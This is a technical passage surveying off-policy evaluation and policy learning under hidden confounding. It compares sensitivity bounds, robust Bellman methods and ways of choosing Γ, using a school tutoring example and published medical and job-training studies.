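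For always helping at Γ = 2, this gives about 0.562 with 10,000 pupils, compared with 0.529 from the Hoeffding test. Most of the gain comes from dividing by the total weight, which raises the estimate from 0.548 to 0.575. The rest comes from a smaller allowance for sampling error, 0.013 instead of 0.018. The interval's coverage approaches 95% only as the log grows, so coverage is not guaranteed for a log of a given size. The interval is least reliable when a few records of a rare action carry most of the weight, because a resampled log can leave them out.

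### Searching for an improvement

A school usually wants to find a better policy, not just to test one. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, by Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou, compares candidates with a fixed baseline policy π₀, such as treating nobody. The regret of a policy is its average loss minus the baseline's, so a negative regret is an improvement. For each candidate π, the method finds the largest regret that the permitted weights allow,

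max over W of Σₐ [ Σᵢ (π(a | sᵢ) − π₀(a | sᵢ)) Wᵢ Lᵢ / Σᵢ Wᵢ ],

where the inner sums cover the people who got action a. It then chooses the candidate for which this worst-case regret is lowest. Where the two policies agree, the difference in parentheses is zero and the weights don't matter. The baseline's own worst-case regret is therefore exactly zero, and if the baseline is among the candidates, the method can always fall back on it.

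Their safety theorem adds a confidence margin. If the true weights lie within the permitted limits, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen policy satisfies, in the case of two actions,

true regret ≤ estimated worst-case regret + [(BK + 3)/ν] × √( 2 ln(20/δ) / n ).

Here B is the largest possible loss, ν is a floor on the true propensities, and K grows with the complexity of the set of candidates. The margin accounts for the search over candidates, so the analyst doesn't need to hold back data. Kallus and Zhou conclude that the policy does no harm "up to vanishing factors", but these factors are large in practice. With 10,000 pupils, losses of at most 1, δ = 0.05 and a floor of 0.2, the margin is 0.52 even if K is zero. Reducing it to 0.02 would take nearly 7 million pupils. The theorem also assumes the nominal propensities are known. At Γ = 2, misestimating a propensity of 0.5 by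 0.01 for everyone would add about 0.4 under their formula. The theorem is a reason to expect the method to work in large samples, but a school would still need a separate safety test.

Kallus and Zhou's case study used hormone replacement therapy, where confounding had already misled doctors. The observational part of the Women's Health Initiative, a large US study, suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%. One arm of the parallel randomized trial was stopped early because the disease had become more common among the treated women. Kallus and Zhou trained policies on 48,458 women from the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women from the trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure, with an artificial bonus for treatment to represent its other benefits.

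With moderate bonuses, policies that ignored confounding did worse than treating nobody, while the robust policy did better at some values of Γ. With a small bonus, treating nobody was probably best, and the robust policy avoided the harm but brought no improvement. When the bonus was large enough to make treatment good for almost everyone, the robust policy treated too few women and did worse than the ordinary policy.

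### A sharper estimate

Kallus and Zhou don't require the weights to average correctly for each kind of record, so their worst-case regret can be too pessimistic, and their method falls back on the baseline more often than it should. Hess and colleagues instead start from the sharp bound for each action in each situation, which depends on the nominal propensity, a quantile of the results, and the average results above and below that quantile.

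Inserting fitted values of these quantities directly into the formula would let errors in the fits shift the estimate. The estimator of Hess and colleagues corrects for this by estimating the shift from the same records and subtracting it. The remaining shift depends on products and squares of the fitting errors, which shrink faster than the errors themselves. In large samples, the estimate then has the lowest variance possible without further assumptions. Like the theory of quantile balancing, this result requires continuous outcomes.

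They compared four methods on simulated data with two actions, averaged the results over ten runs, and gave both robust methods the true Γ. The table shows how much each learned policy reduced the average loss compared with choosing actions at random.

| True Γ | Ordinary weighting | Ordinary doubly robust | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
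| 4 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

At Γ = 2, protecting against confounding made the learned policies worse on balance. At Γ = 4 and above, the sharp estimator clearly produced the best policies. These results don't show how often a test based on the bound would approve a harmful policy.

The same distinction matters in an experiment with the International Stroke Trial, which randomized patients to aspirin, heparin, both or neither. Hess and colleagues created confounding by deleting 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then hiding the blood pressure readings. Their method found its best policy at Γ = 24. But if the four groups were equally large and half the patients had above-average blood pressure,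 the deletions changed the odds of any treatment by a factor of only about 2. So the Γ that produces the best policy can be very different from the one that describes the confounding.

### Does a negative estimate guarantee no harm?

Hess and colleagues write that if the estimated upper bound on regret is negative, the new policy is guaranteed to improve on the baseline and do no harm. Their own corollary doesn't support this. It states that, with probability 1 − δ, the true regret is at most the estimated bound plus

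The expression is 4C × ( 𝓡 + (5/2) √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ) ), where C = 2(1 + 1/Γ + Γ) × the largest absolute outcome.

The term 𝓡 measures the complexity of the set of candidate policies and can be as low as zero for a single policy. Even at zero, the margin is 0.95 with 10,000 records, outcomes between 0 and 1, Γ = 2 and δ = 0.05. By this formula, an estimated regret of −0.03 would be conclusive only with about 10 million records. The formula also doesn't account for errors in the fitted propensities and quantiles.

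The margin is loose, but some margin is necessary. If the confounding is as bad as Γ allows and the new policy's value is equal to the baseline's, the estimate is approximately normal around zero, so it is negative in about half of all logs. If the new policy is instead worse by one standard error, the estimate is still negative in about 16% of logs. Searching through many policies makes it more likely that a worse policy will have a negative estimate.

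Reserving data for a safety test solves most of this. The policy passes only if its estimated worst-case regret on the reserved data, plus 1.645 standard errors, is below zero. The efficient estimator suits this test because its standard error is small and easy to compute from the individual records. The 95% confidence level is approximate, and it holds only if Γ is large enough and the fitted quantities are accurate enough.

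Another weakness of the regret bound formula is that it calculates the new policy's worst possible value and the baseline's best possible value separately, even where the policies agree. In the tutoring example at Γ = 4, the value of never helping lies between 0.263 and 0.638, so comparing never helping with itself would give a possible loss of 0.375. The error is on the safe side, but it could block a policy that changes only a few well-supported decisions.

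### Keeping the baseline where the evidence is unclear

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, derive a sharp bound that depends only on the differences between the two policies. Suppose that, at the chosen Γ, the effect of help on the average result for pupils with record s lies between τ⁻(s) and τ⁺(s). The worst-case change is then d × τ⁻(s) if the new policy raises the probability of help by d, and −d × τ⁺(s) if it lowers the probability by d. Averaging these changes over all records gives the smallest improvement compatible with the log.

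The best rule under this criterion follows directly, provided the school can choose any action for each kind of record:

- If the whole interval is above zero, help these pupils.
- If the whole interval is below zero, don't help them.
- If the interval contains zero, do whatever the baseline does.

In the last case, τ⁻ is negative and τ⁺ is positive, so changing the baseline policy in either direction could make things worse. In the tutoring example at Γ = 4, the effect of help lies between −0.18 and 0.57. If the baseline is never to help, the rule keeps it, which is correct because help lowers every pupil's chance of passing. At Γ = 2, the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.48, and the rule wrongly switches to helping everyone. As Γ grows, every interval eventually includes zero and the rule reproduces the baseline.

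The maximin rule, which selects the policy with the highest worst-case value, can give a different answer. At Γ = 4, always helping has a higher worst-case value than never helping, even though it could be 0.18 worse than that baseline. The two criteria can therefore disagree, as Jin and colleagues note they can whenever Γ exceeds 1, although Hess and colleagues describe them as equivalent. A third criterion minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best policy. Under it, the school would help a random 76% of pupils, because the possible gain from help is about three times the possible loss. Of the three criteria, only the comparison with the baseline guards against doing worse than the baseline.

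Jin and colleagues tested the first two criteria in a simulation with a true Γ of about 4.5. The baseline-relative rule gave better average results when the assumed Γ was too low, and the rule based on worst-case value did better when it was too high. A policy that ignored confounding treated 95% of people.

They also studied 9,223 applicants to a US job-training programme. A lottery decided who was eligible, but about 23% of applicants did not follow their assignment, so those who took the training may have been more motivated. With Γ = 1, the learned policy assigned training to nearly everyone. At Γ = 1.5 and above, the baseline-relative rule assigned it to almost nobody, because the lower limit of the estimated effect was below zero for nearly every applicant. At Γ = 2, the policy that maximized the worst-case value still selected applicants with at least 10.5 years of education and previous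 earnings below $35,144.

The baseline in these comparisons is a fixed rule, such as training nobody, and a policy that beats it may not beat current practice. In the tutoring example, the teachers use impressions that the register doesn't record, so no rule based on the register can copy their decisions. An extension by Jin and colleagues therefore adds the option of leaving the decision to whoever makes it now. For each kind of record, the value of that option is the average logged result, which doesn't depend on Γ. When the aim is to maximize worst-case value, the rule imposes an action only if the action's lower bound exceeds that average. In the tutoring example at Γ = 4, neither action's lower bound exceeds it, so the decision stays with the teachers.

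With this option available, the job-training policy changed abruptly, from requiring 93.5% of applicants to take the training and excluding the rest at Γ = 1 to letting 98.5% of applicants choose for themselves at Γ = 1.5. A similar analysis of 3,826 children covered Head Start (a US preschool programme for low-income families), other preschools and no preschool. Its policy left the choice to families for 91% of children at Γ = 1.5 and 96% at Γ = 2 and above.

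The theory behind these rules bounds the learned policy's average shortfall relative to the best robust policy, and this bound shrinks with the square root of the sample size. It doesn't bound the probability that the learned policy is worse than current practice, so the policy would still have to pass a safety test to get that guarantee.

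## What happens when many decisions in a row are confounded?

When a hidden trait influences every decision, the bias can grow with each decision until the estimate is almost entirely wrong. Namkoong and colleagues show this with an example in which the actions have no effect at all.

### Weak confounding over ten weeks

Suppose half the pupils at a school are motivated and always pass, the other half always fail, and weekly help makes no difference. Each week, the teacher helps a motivated pupil with probability √Γ/(1 + √Γ) and any other pupil with probability 1/(1 + √Γ). The odds of getting help are then Γ times as high for motivated pupils, the largest ratio Rosenbaum's model allows. At Γ = 1.5 the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, a difference few observers would notice.

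The true value of always helping is 0.5. An analyst who estimates every propensity correctly from the recorded history gives weight only to pupils who got help in all T weeks, so the estimate is the share of those pupils who passed. Each week of help multiplies the odds that a pupil is motivated by √Γ, which gives

estimate = Γ^(T/2) / (1 + Γ^(T/2)).

After ten weeks at Γ = 1.5, the odds are 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1, and the estimate is 0.88.

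| Decisions | Γ = 1.1 | Γ = 1.5 | Γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.999 |

By the same calculation, the estimated value of never helping is 0.12, so ten weeks of useless help appear to raise the pass rate by 76 percentage points. Only about one pupil in 690 gets help every week, so Hoeffding's lower bound would typically pass 0.5 only once the log held about 5 million pupils. A bound based on Student's t-test would typically pass 0.5 at about 11,000 pupils.

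The error factors from confounding multiply across decisions, as they do when propensities are badly estimated. Under Rosenbaum's limit of 1.5, a trajectory's true weight after ten decisions can be up to 1.5¹⁰ (about 58) times larger or smaller than its nominal weight. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that when hidden variables can affect every decision, the validity of off-policy evaluation "can almost always be questioned".

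### One confounded decision

They therefore study a narrower problem, in which hidden variables influence only one decision and the analyst knows which one. This can be realistic when an expert makes an initial judgment and staff then follow a protocol based on recorded measurements. In sepsis care, for example, unrecorded conditions may affect whether a patient gets antibiotics on arrival, while later treatment depends on vital signs and lab results.

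The odds limit gives a naive lower bound. The confounded decision can change a trajectory's weight by at most a factor of Γ, so the analyst divides every positive return by Γ and multiplies every negative one by Γ. In the single-decision tutoring example, where half of all pupils got help and 73% of those pupils passed, the bound at Γ = 2 is 0.73/2 = 0.365.

The naive bound is too pessimistic because it also discounts the results of pupils who did get help, which the log records. Only the unhelped pupils' results under help are unknown. The tighter bound keeps the recorded part and replaces the unknown part with a cautious prediction κ:

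lower bound = β(help) × average result of helped pupils + (1 − β(help)) × κ.

To find κ, the analyst fits a prediction f to the helped pupils' results R by minimizing an asymmetric squared loss,

ℓ(R − f) = ½(R − f)² if R ≥ f, and ½Γ(R − f)² if R < f.

At Γ = 1, the best prediction is the ordinary average. A larger Γ penalizes overprediction more, so the best prediction falls. For passes and failures, it is 0.73/(0.73 + 0.27Γ).

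| Γ (Rosenbaum's model) | Naive bound | Cautious prediction κ | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.730 | 0.730 | 0.730 |
| 2 | 0.365 | 0.575 | 0.652 |
| 4 | 0.183 | 0.403 | 0.567 |
| Γ at which the bound meets 0.575 | 1.27 | | 3.73 |

The last row gives the design sensitivity, the value of Γ at which a conclusion stops being supported. Here the conclusion is that always helping beats current practice.

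With several decisions, the outcome in the loss is the trajectory's return multiplied by the importance weights of the decisions after the confounded one. This averages over what the evaluation policy would do later, so the analyst needs only one regression for each action available at the confounded step. With five decisions and eight actions each, that means eight regressions, while fitting a separate one for every sequence of actions would take 32,768.

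### Simulated sepsis and autism care

Namkoong and colleagues tested both bounds in the sepsis simulator of Oberst and Sontag, which has 1,440 patient states and eight combinations of three treatments. An episode has at most five decisions. Discharge scores +1 and death −1. The researchers compared two policies that differed only at the first step, where one always gives antibiotics and the other never does. Giving antibiotics was truly better.

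The simulation created confounding by letting its clinicians see part of the randomness that determined how each patient would progress. At a true confounding level Γ* of 5, patients with good prospects got antibiotics with probability 0.69 and the others with probability 0.31. The clinicians' later choices did not depend on the hidden variable.

Even at Γ* = 2, standard estimates exaggerated the advantage of antibiotics. At Γ* = 5, the tighter method still ranked the two policies correctly for assumed values of Γ up to 5.6, where the lower bound for antibiotics met the upper bound for withholding them. The naive bounds met at Γ = 1.75. So an analyst who assumed the correct level of confounding, Γ = 5, could have reached the right conclusion only with the tighter method.

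The autism simulation is based on a randomized trial of ways to help minimally verbal children speak. Children start with either language therapy or a speech-generating device, and after 12 weeks clinicians can add the device for those who started with therapy. Devices are scarce, so clinicians may give them to the children they expect to benefit most, for reasons they don't record. This confounds only the second decision, because the first is random.

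The comparison is between an adaptive policy, which starts with therapy and adds the device for slow responders, and a policy that uses the device throughout. In a version where the adaptive policy was truly worse and Γ* = 2, the standard estimate wrongly favored it, but the lower bound at Γ = 2 showed that confounding could explain its apparent advantage. In a version where the adaptive policy was better, the tighter bound supported it up to Γ = 4.2. In data without confounding, the tighter bound supported it up to Γ = 2.78 and the naive bound up to Γ = 1.32.

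The method still relies on importance weights, and Namkoong and colleagues report that estimation becomes difficult beyond about ten steps because too few trajectories resemble those the evaluation policy would produce. Extending the method to even two to five confounded decisions would require optimizing over products of unknown ratios. That problem is nonconvex, so the duality argument behind the asymmetric loss would no longer apply.

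### Lasting and passing influences

The ten-week bias is large because motivation never changes. Suppose instead that each pupil has good and bad weeks at random, that the teacher helps with probability 0.55 in a good week and 0.45 in a bad one, and that a pupil's score is the share of good weeks. The true value of always helping is again 0.5, but the estimate is now 0.55 whether there is one week or ten, because each week's confounding biases only that week's result.

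*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) explains that earlier papers disagreed about whether useful bounds are possible over long horizons because they differed on whether the hidden variable persists or is drawn afresh each period. If it is drawn afresh, the recorded situation still has the Markov property under any policy that uses only the record, and hidden variables distort only the estimated probability of moving from one situation to the next. A central bank adjusting interest rates after oil shocks might satisfy this condition. Medical records usually don't, because omitted variables such as socio-economic status or an undocumented chronic illness persist between visits.

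A somewhat weaker condition is enough. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, call a confounder memoryless if, given the current recorded situation, it is independent of everything that came before. A patient's frailty could qualify if the record included up-to-date measures of daily functioning that captured the part of frailty that persists over time. Adding the previous few situations and actions to the record can also make the condition hold for hidden variables that depend only on the recent past, such as an unrecorded side effect of the last treatment.

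The log can also provide evidence about whether hidden variables persist from one decision to the next. In the ten-week example, the nominal probability of help is 0.50 in the first week but about 0.54 in the tenth for a pupil who got help in all nine earlier weeks, because past help is evidence about the pupil's motivation. Bruns-Smith and Zhou prove that, under certain conditions, the recorded process is Markovian exactly when the hidden variables are memoryless, and they propose a regression test for this.

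The test can't rule out confounding, because it can't detect a memoryless confounder. It also assumes that the recorded and hidden variables together form a Markov process, and that the hidden variable's different influences don't cancel out in the log. If the data fail the test and the likely cause is a lasting trait, Bruns-Smith and Zhou advise against using their method and recommend better measurement or a model that explicitly represents the hidden trait.

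### Bounds for an endless process

Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, extend the marginal sensitivity model to a process that never ends. The quantity they bound is the long-run average reward. They avoid products of weights by using occupancy ratios, as marginalized importance weighting does, with one ratio w(s) for each situation. The correct ratios average 1 and satisfy

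E[ w(s) π(a | s) / β(a | s, u) | s′ = k ] = w(k) for every next situation k,

where u is the hidden variable. This is the usual balance condition on visits, except that the true propensity β(a | s, u) is unknown and only Γ limits it.

For any proposed set of ratios, a linear program can check whether some permitted propensities would satisfy the equation. The lower bound is the smallest average reward produced by any set of ratios that passes this check. Kallus and Zhou prove that this bound is sharp under their assumptions.

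Computing the worst case is much harder than checking one candidate, because the ratios and the propensities are multiplied together. An exact reformulation grows faster than exponentially with the number of situations. Larger problems are solved with gradient descent, which may stop before it reaches the minimum. The lower bound is then too high, which is the dangerous direction for a safety test.

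In a random walk between two states, the behavior policy chose one action with probability 1/4 or 3/4 depending on a hidden variable, so the true Γ was 3. The bounds computed with Γ = 3 contained the true average reward of 1.5 in every version of the walk. In a nine-square grid with hidden wind, the estimated bounds stabilized as the log grew from 250 to 10,000 steps, though errors in small samples were larger when Γ was large.

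Kallus and Zhou say that their assumption also covers a fixed personal trait, but this conflicts with their requirement that the process keep revisiting all combinations of recorded and hidden variables. That can't happen if each person's hidden variable never changes. Bruns-Smith treats a fixed trait as the standard example of what the method excludes.

### Finite horizons and a worst case at each step

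For a finite number of decisions, Bruns-Smith applies the one-step bound at each decision, working backwards from the last. At each step, the analyst already knows the lowest possible value of every next situation. A linear program then reweights the logged transitions to make the average of those values as low as possible. Γ determines the range of permitted weights, which must average 1.

A second version adds a limit Δ on how strongly the hidden variable changes the odds of reaching each next situation. It also requires each set of true action probabilities to sum to 1. The limit Δ helps when experts know something about the mechanism, such as that the hidden variable barely affects how patients progress. In that case, even strong confounding of the treatment decision can cause only a little bias.

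Bruns-Smith compared this second version with the tighter bound of Namkoong and colleagues in four small simulated environments. Only the first decision was confounded, because their bound allows only one confounded decision.

| Environment | Decisions | Current policy's value | New policy, ignoring confounding | Namkoong and colleagues' lower bound | Bruns-Smith's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
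| Toy problem | 5 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Graph | 4 | −0.18 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Mountain car | 20 | −18.2 | −15.7 | −64.5 | −16.0 |
| Grid | 8 | −0.50 | −0.36 | −2.39 | −0.41 |

Bruns-Smith's bound supports the new policy in three of the four environments, and the older bound in one. Part of the gap arises because Rosenbaum's Γ is roughly the square of Tan's. When Bruns-Smith used the same number in both models, the older bound improved in the first two environments but remained unusable in the other two. Most of the remaining advantage depends on assuming that the hidden variable doesn't persist, so the comparison doesn't show that Bruns-Smith's method is better for medical records.

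### The robust Bellman equation

Bruns-Smith and Zhou solve the one-step problem with a formula, which makes the method practical for detailed records. Let Y = r + V⁻(s′) be the reward at this step plus the lowest possible value of the next situation. For a given situation and action, the robust Bellman equation is

Q⁻(s, a) = E[Y | s, a] − (1 − α) × ( E[Y | s, a] − tail average of Y ),

where α = β(a | s) + (1 − β(a | s))/Γ, and the tail average is the mean of the lowest 1/(Γ + 1) share of Y. At Γ = 1, α is 1 and the penalty vanishes, leaving the ordinary Bellman equation. The penalty is also small for actions that the behavior policy nearly always took.

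With one decision, this reproduces the sharp bound from the tutoring example. At Γ = 2 and a nominal propensity of 0.5, α is 0.75. The lowest third of helped pupils' results are mostly failures and average 0.19, so the lower bound is 0.73 − 0.25 × (0.73 − 0.19) = 0.595.

Robust fitted-Q evaluation applies the equation from the last decision back to the first:

1. Estimate the nominal propensities, which determine α.
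2. Fit a quantile regression to Y, to find the cutoff for the lowest 1/(Γ + 1) share.
3. Subtract the penalty from each logged outcome, and fit an ordinary regression of the result on the situation and action.
4. Use the fitted values as the next-situation values for the decision before.

Because of a correction in the third step, errors in the estimated cutoff affect the result only through their squares. The method never multiplies inverse propensities across decisions.

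An example shows how much this helps. Suppose that each week a pupil is either on track or behind, and passes if on track at the end. Half the pupils in each situation get help. Among helped pupils, 80% of those on track are still on track a week later, and 50% of those who were behind have caught up. The table gives the value of always helping a pupil who starts on track, with Γ = 1.5 in Tan's model. In the middle column, every trajectory has the lowest weight that Γ permits.

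| Weeks | Ignoring confounding | Lower bound from multiplied weights | Lower bound from the robust Bellman equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.63 |

The robust bound stops falling because a pupil's situation after ten weeks depends very little on the first few weeks. If the score were a total over all weeks, the gap would keep growing roughly in proportion to the number of weeks. Bruns-Smith likewise found that the range widened as the horizon grew to 200 steps. The multiplied weights give a much lower bound, but unlike the robust Bellman bound, it also holds for a confounder that lasts the whole ten weeks, provided the nominal propensities take account of the full history.

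With two actions, the robust Bellman bound is sharp under the memoryless assumption and the odds limit. With more actions, it is still valid but may be too low, because the worst cases for different actions can require incompatible true propensities. Bruns-Smith's second version avoids this at each step by requiring the propensities to sum to one across actions, but its bound can still be loose over short horizons.

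Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, obtain a sharp bound for any number of actions by instead assuming that the true probability of each next situation is between 1/Λ and Λ times the probability in the log. The equation has the same form, with 1/Λ in place of α and a tail share of 1/(Λ + 1). Their limit also covers changes in the environment after the log was collected, such as a new exam.

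The bound is sharp only for that assumption, which can be looser than a limit on the teacher's odds. Setting Λ = 2 covers everything Γ = 2 allows, but it lowers the one-week tutoring bound from 0.595 to 0.46. Bruns-Smith and Zhou also argue that a limit on transition probabilities is harder to justify, because practitioners can reason more credibly about how people chose the actions.

### Bounds without Γ

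Some bounds hold however strongly hidden variables influenced the decisions. The thesis *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) develops such bounds for sequences of decisions. The simplest bound of this kind extends Manski's. It uses the actual results of pupils whose every logged action matched the new policy and gives everyone else the lowest possible result. In the on-track example, about one pupil in 1,024 gets help in all ten weeks, so the lower bound is 0.0007.

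The causal Bellman equation gives a higher bound by making the worst-case assumption at each step instead of for the whole trajectory. It originated with Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim. For a fixed evaluation policy it is

Q⁻(s, a) = β(a | s) × E[ r + γV⁻(s′) | s, a ] + (1 − β(a | s)) × [ r_min + γ min V⁻ ],

where γ is the discount factor, r_min the lowest possible reward and min V⁻ the lowest value of any situation. When the logged action matches a, the equation uses what followed. When it doesn't, the equation assumes the worst reward and the worst next situation. This is essentially what the robust Bellman equation becomes as Γ grows without limit.

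In the on-track example, with no discounting and only the final result counting, this gives a lower bound of 0.29 after ten weeks, compared with 0.12 from multiplied weights at Γ = 1.5. The bound is higher, even though it allows confounding of any strength, because it assumes that the hidden variables are drawn afresh at each step. Over a long horizon, whether confounders persist can therefore matter more than how strong they are.

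A safety test based on this bound would still never approve a new policy over current practice. Whenever the logged action differs from a, the equation replaces the outcome that followed with the worst possible one, so each step can only lower the value the behavior policy achieved. Manski's bound for one decision has the same limitation.

The equation can still guide the search for a policy. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) adapted it to choose the best action at each step and used a neural network to approximate the values. They tested the method on twelve Atari video games. An expert program saw the whole screen. The learning program saw the expert's actions, but part of its screen was masked. In Pong, the mask hid the opponent. The expert aimed for the center when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so central shots looked better to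 the learning program than they were.

| Method | Average score (random play = 0, expert = 1) |
|---|---|
| Causal method, learning from the expert | 1.04 |
| Standard deep Q-network, learning from the expert | 0.10 |
| The same with a memory component | 0.09 |
| Standard deep Q-network, playing the masked game itself | 0.13 |

The causal method beat the expert in seven games. In Pong it scored 21.0, while the standard methods scored between −20.8 and −20.4. Each method had one million steps of experience. The standard network that played the games itself usually began to improve after three million steps, so its low score partly reflects the short training.

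These scores show that the learned policies played well, but they don't test whether the lower bounds were correct. The theory requires a fresh hidden variable at every step, but an opponent's position barely changes from one video frame to the next. The program also checks only a sample of the possible next situations to find the worst one, so it can miss the true minimum and set the bound too high.

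Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, use the opposite bound, assuming the best possible outcome whenever the logged action differs. They prove that the equation has a unique solution in an endless process if every action has some chance of appearing in every situation. They give simulated robots a small extra reward for moving towards situations with a high upper bound. This speeds up learning without changing which policy is best, and robots trained this way outperformed those trained with no extra reward or with rewards that ignored confounding.

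With continuous movements, any exact action has probability zero, so Juliani and colleagues replace parts of the equation with approximations that the proof doesn't cover. Errors in the shaping reward are fairly harmless here because the robot keeps learning from its own trials. A school or hospital that has to decide from old records alone can't correct errors this way.

### Confidence guarantees

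Most of these results concern the bound an analyst could calculate from an unlimited log. A consistent estimator converges to that bound as the log grows, but the estimate can still be too high in about half of all logs, as with a single decision.

| Method | Hidden variables allowed | Limit on their influence | Result for a finite log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namkoong and colleagues | Lasting or passing, affecting one known decision | Γ (Rosenbaum) | Consistent |
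| Kallus and Zhou | Memoryless | Γ (Tan) | Consistent, if the search finds the true minimum |
| Bruns-Smith | Fresh each period | Γ (Tan), and optionally Δ | Simulations |
| Bruns-Smith and Zhou | Memoryless | Γ (Tan) | Limits on how fast the error shrinks |
| Bennett and colleagues | Fresh each period | Λ on next situations | Approximate confidence bound |
| Li and colleagues | Fresh each period | None | Game scores |
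| Juliani and colleagues | Fresh each period | None | Robot simulations |

Bennett and colleagues provide the only confidence bound in the table. Their estimator combines estimates of the robust values, the occupancy ratios for the worst-case environment, and the cutoffs. If the errors in all three shrink faster than n^−1/4, the estimator is approximately normal, and subtracting 1.64 standard errors from the estimate gives a 95% lower bound. They also identify cases in which a badly fitted component makes the range too wide instead of too narrow. The theory assumes independent transitions, but transitions from the same pupil are usually related.

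They tested the estimator on a simulated control problem with 20,000 transitions and ten repetitions. The estimator had the lowest mean squared error at every value of Λ, although the improvement over robust fitted-Q evaluation alone was modest once Λ exceeded 1. At Λ = 4, for example, its error was 0.0087, compared with 0.0098 for robust fitted-Q evaluation alone. Ten repetitions are too few to check a 95% coverage rate.

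A school that needs a guarantee at any sample size, and can't rule out lasting confounders, can still use the lowest permitted weight for every trajectory and subtract Hoeffding's allowance. In the ten-week example at Γ = 1.5, the largest weighted return is about 165. With known nominal propensities, the school would need about 16 million pupils to reduce the allowance to 0.05. The typical lower bound would still be only 0.07, for a policy with an estimated value of 0.71.

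## How strong could the hidden confounding be?

A safety test on a confounded log needs a Γ at least as large as the true one. A school can't work out the true Γ from its log, because the two schools with identical logs have true Γs of 4 and 1. It therefore has to choose Γ using information from outside the log, or find a method that doesn't require choosing Γ.

### Asking the people who made the decisions

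The school can start by asking the teachers how many of ten motivated pupils they would help, and how many of ten unmotivated pupils with the same record. The nominal odds of help are 1, so answers of 8 and 2 imply a Γ of 4. Answers of 7 and 3 imply 2.33, and answers of 6 and 4 imply 1.5. The corresponding sharp lower bounds for always helping are 0.456, 0.550 and 0.663, while current practice achieves 0.575. If teachers who helped 8 and 2 remember helping 6 and 4, the school will approve always helping, a harmful policy, because its lower bound of 0.663 is above 0.575.

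Experts may find it easier to say where confounding occurs than how strong it is. In the sepsis example, an emergency physician told Namkoong and colleagues which decision to treat as confounded, but they still had to report results for a range of Γ.

### Dropping a recorded variable

To gauge how strong hidden confounding could be, many analysts delete a recorded variable, estimate the propensities again and see how much the odds change. This is called benchmarking or calibration.

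Suppose the 10,000 pupils in the tutoring example all have good attendance, and the register also covers 10,000 with poor attendance, of whom teachers helped 30%. Without the attendance column, every pupil appears to have a 40% chance of help, or odds of 0.67. With it, the odds are 1 for the first group and 0.43 for the second, so deleting the column shifts them by factors of 1.5 and 1.56. An analyst who assumes that no hidden variable matters more than attendance would set Γ to 1.56. The lower bound for always helping the good attenders is then 0.655, or 0.580 with the simplest Hoeffding test. Both exceed 0.575, so the harmful policy passes. The attendance column could not have revealed that motivation shifted the odds by a factor of 4.

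*Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) states that benchmarking in the marginal sensitivity model assumes leaving out the hidden variable causes the same worst-case error for an individual as leaving out the recorded variable it is compared with. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) likewise notes that benchmarks do not limit the actual confounder without a strong assumption that it resembles the recorded variables. Schools and hospitals usually record what is easy to record, so there is little reason to expect a hidden confounder to resemble the variables in their data.

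The choice of variables to delete also matters. McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, point out that deleting one variable at a time can mislead when several are similar. If the register contains both attendance and punctuality, deleting either may change little because the other carries similar information, while deleting both shows their joint influence. An analyst can also make a result look robust by choosing weak variables for comparison.

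McClean and colleagues build the comparison into the model by limiting hidden confounding to a multiple of measured confounding. One version compares the odds of two people, as Rosenbaum's model does, and applies the multiple to the logarithm of the odds ratio. Good attenders had 2.33 times the odds of poor attenders, so a multiple of 2 allows a hidden variable to create a ratio of up to 2.33², or 5.4. Motivation created a ratio of 16, which is allowed only if the multiple is at least 3.3. The confidence interval also accounts for sampling error in the benchmark. This can widen or narrow the interval, because the benchmark and the main estimate come from the same data and their errors may add up or partly cancel.

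A software release gave researchers a rare chance to check benchmarking against a randomized experiment. In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young and Dillon (2026) studied a Windows feature that Microsoft switched on for a random subset of one group of devices, while users in a similar group could choose whether to turn it on. The feature reduced the probability of the outcome it targeted by 43% in the experiment, compared with a 54% reduction in the best estimate from the voluntary group.

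Young and Dillon measured the strength of a confounder by how much variation it explains, not by odds. By that measure, a hidden variable would have had to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in both adoption and the outcome to reduce the estimated effect to zero. A hidden variable as strong as their benchmark, total device usage, would have moved the estimate by only about one percentage point, but the actual error was about eleven points. For a second outcome, the estimate from the voluntary group matched the experiment, yet it counted as fragile under the same analysis because the effect was tiny.

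Among adopters, the recorded variables predicted the targeted outcome barely better than chance, a warning that an important variable might be missing. Young and Dillon recommend testing whether confounding could move the estimate past a value that matters for the decision, such as the cost of the treatment, rather than only past zero. In a safety test, that value is the performance of current practice.

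### Reporting the design sensitivity

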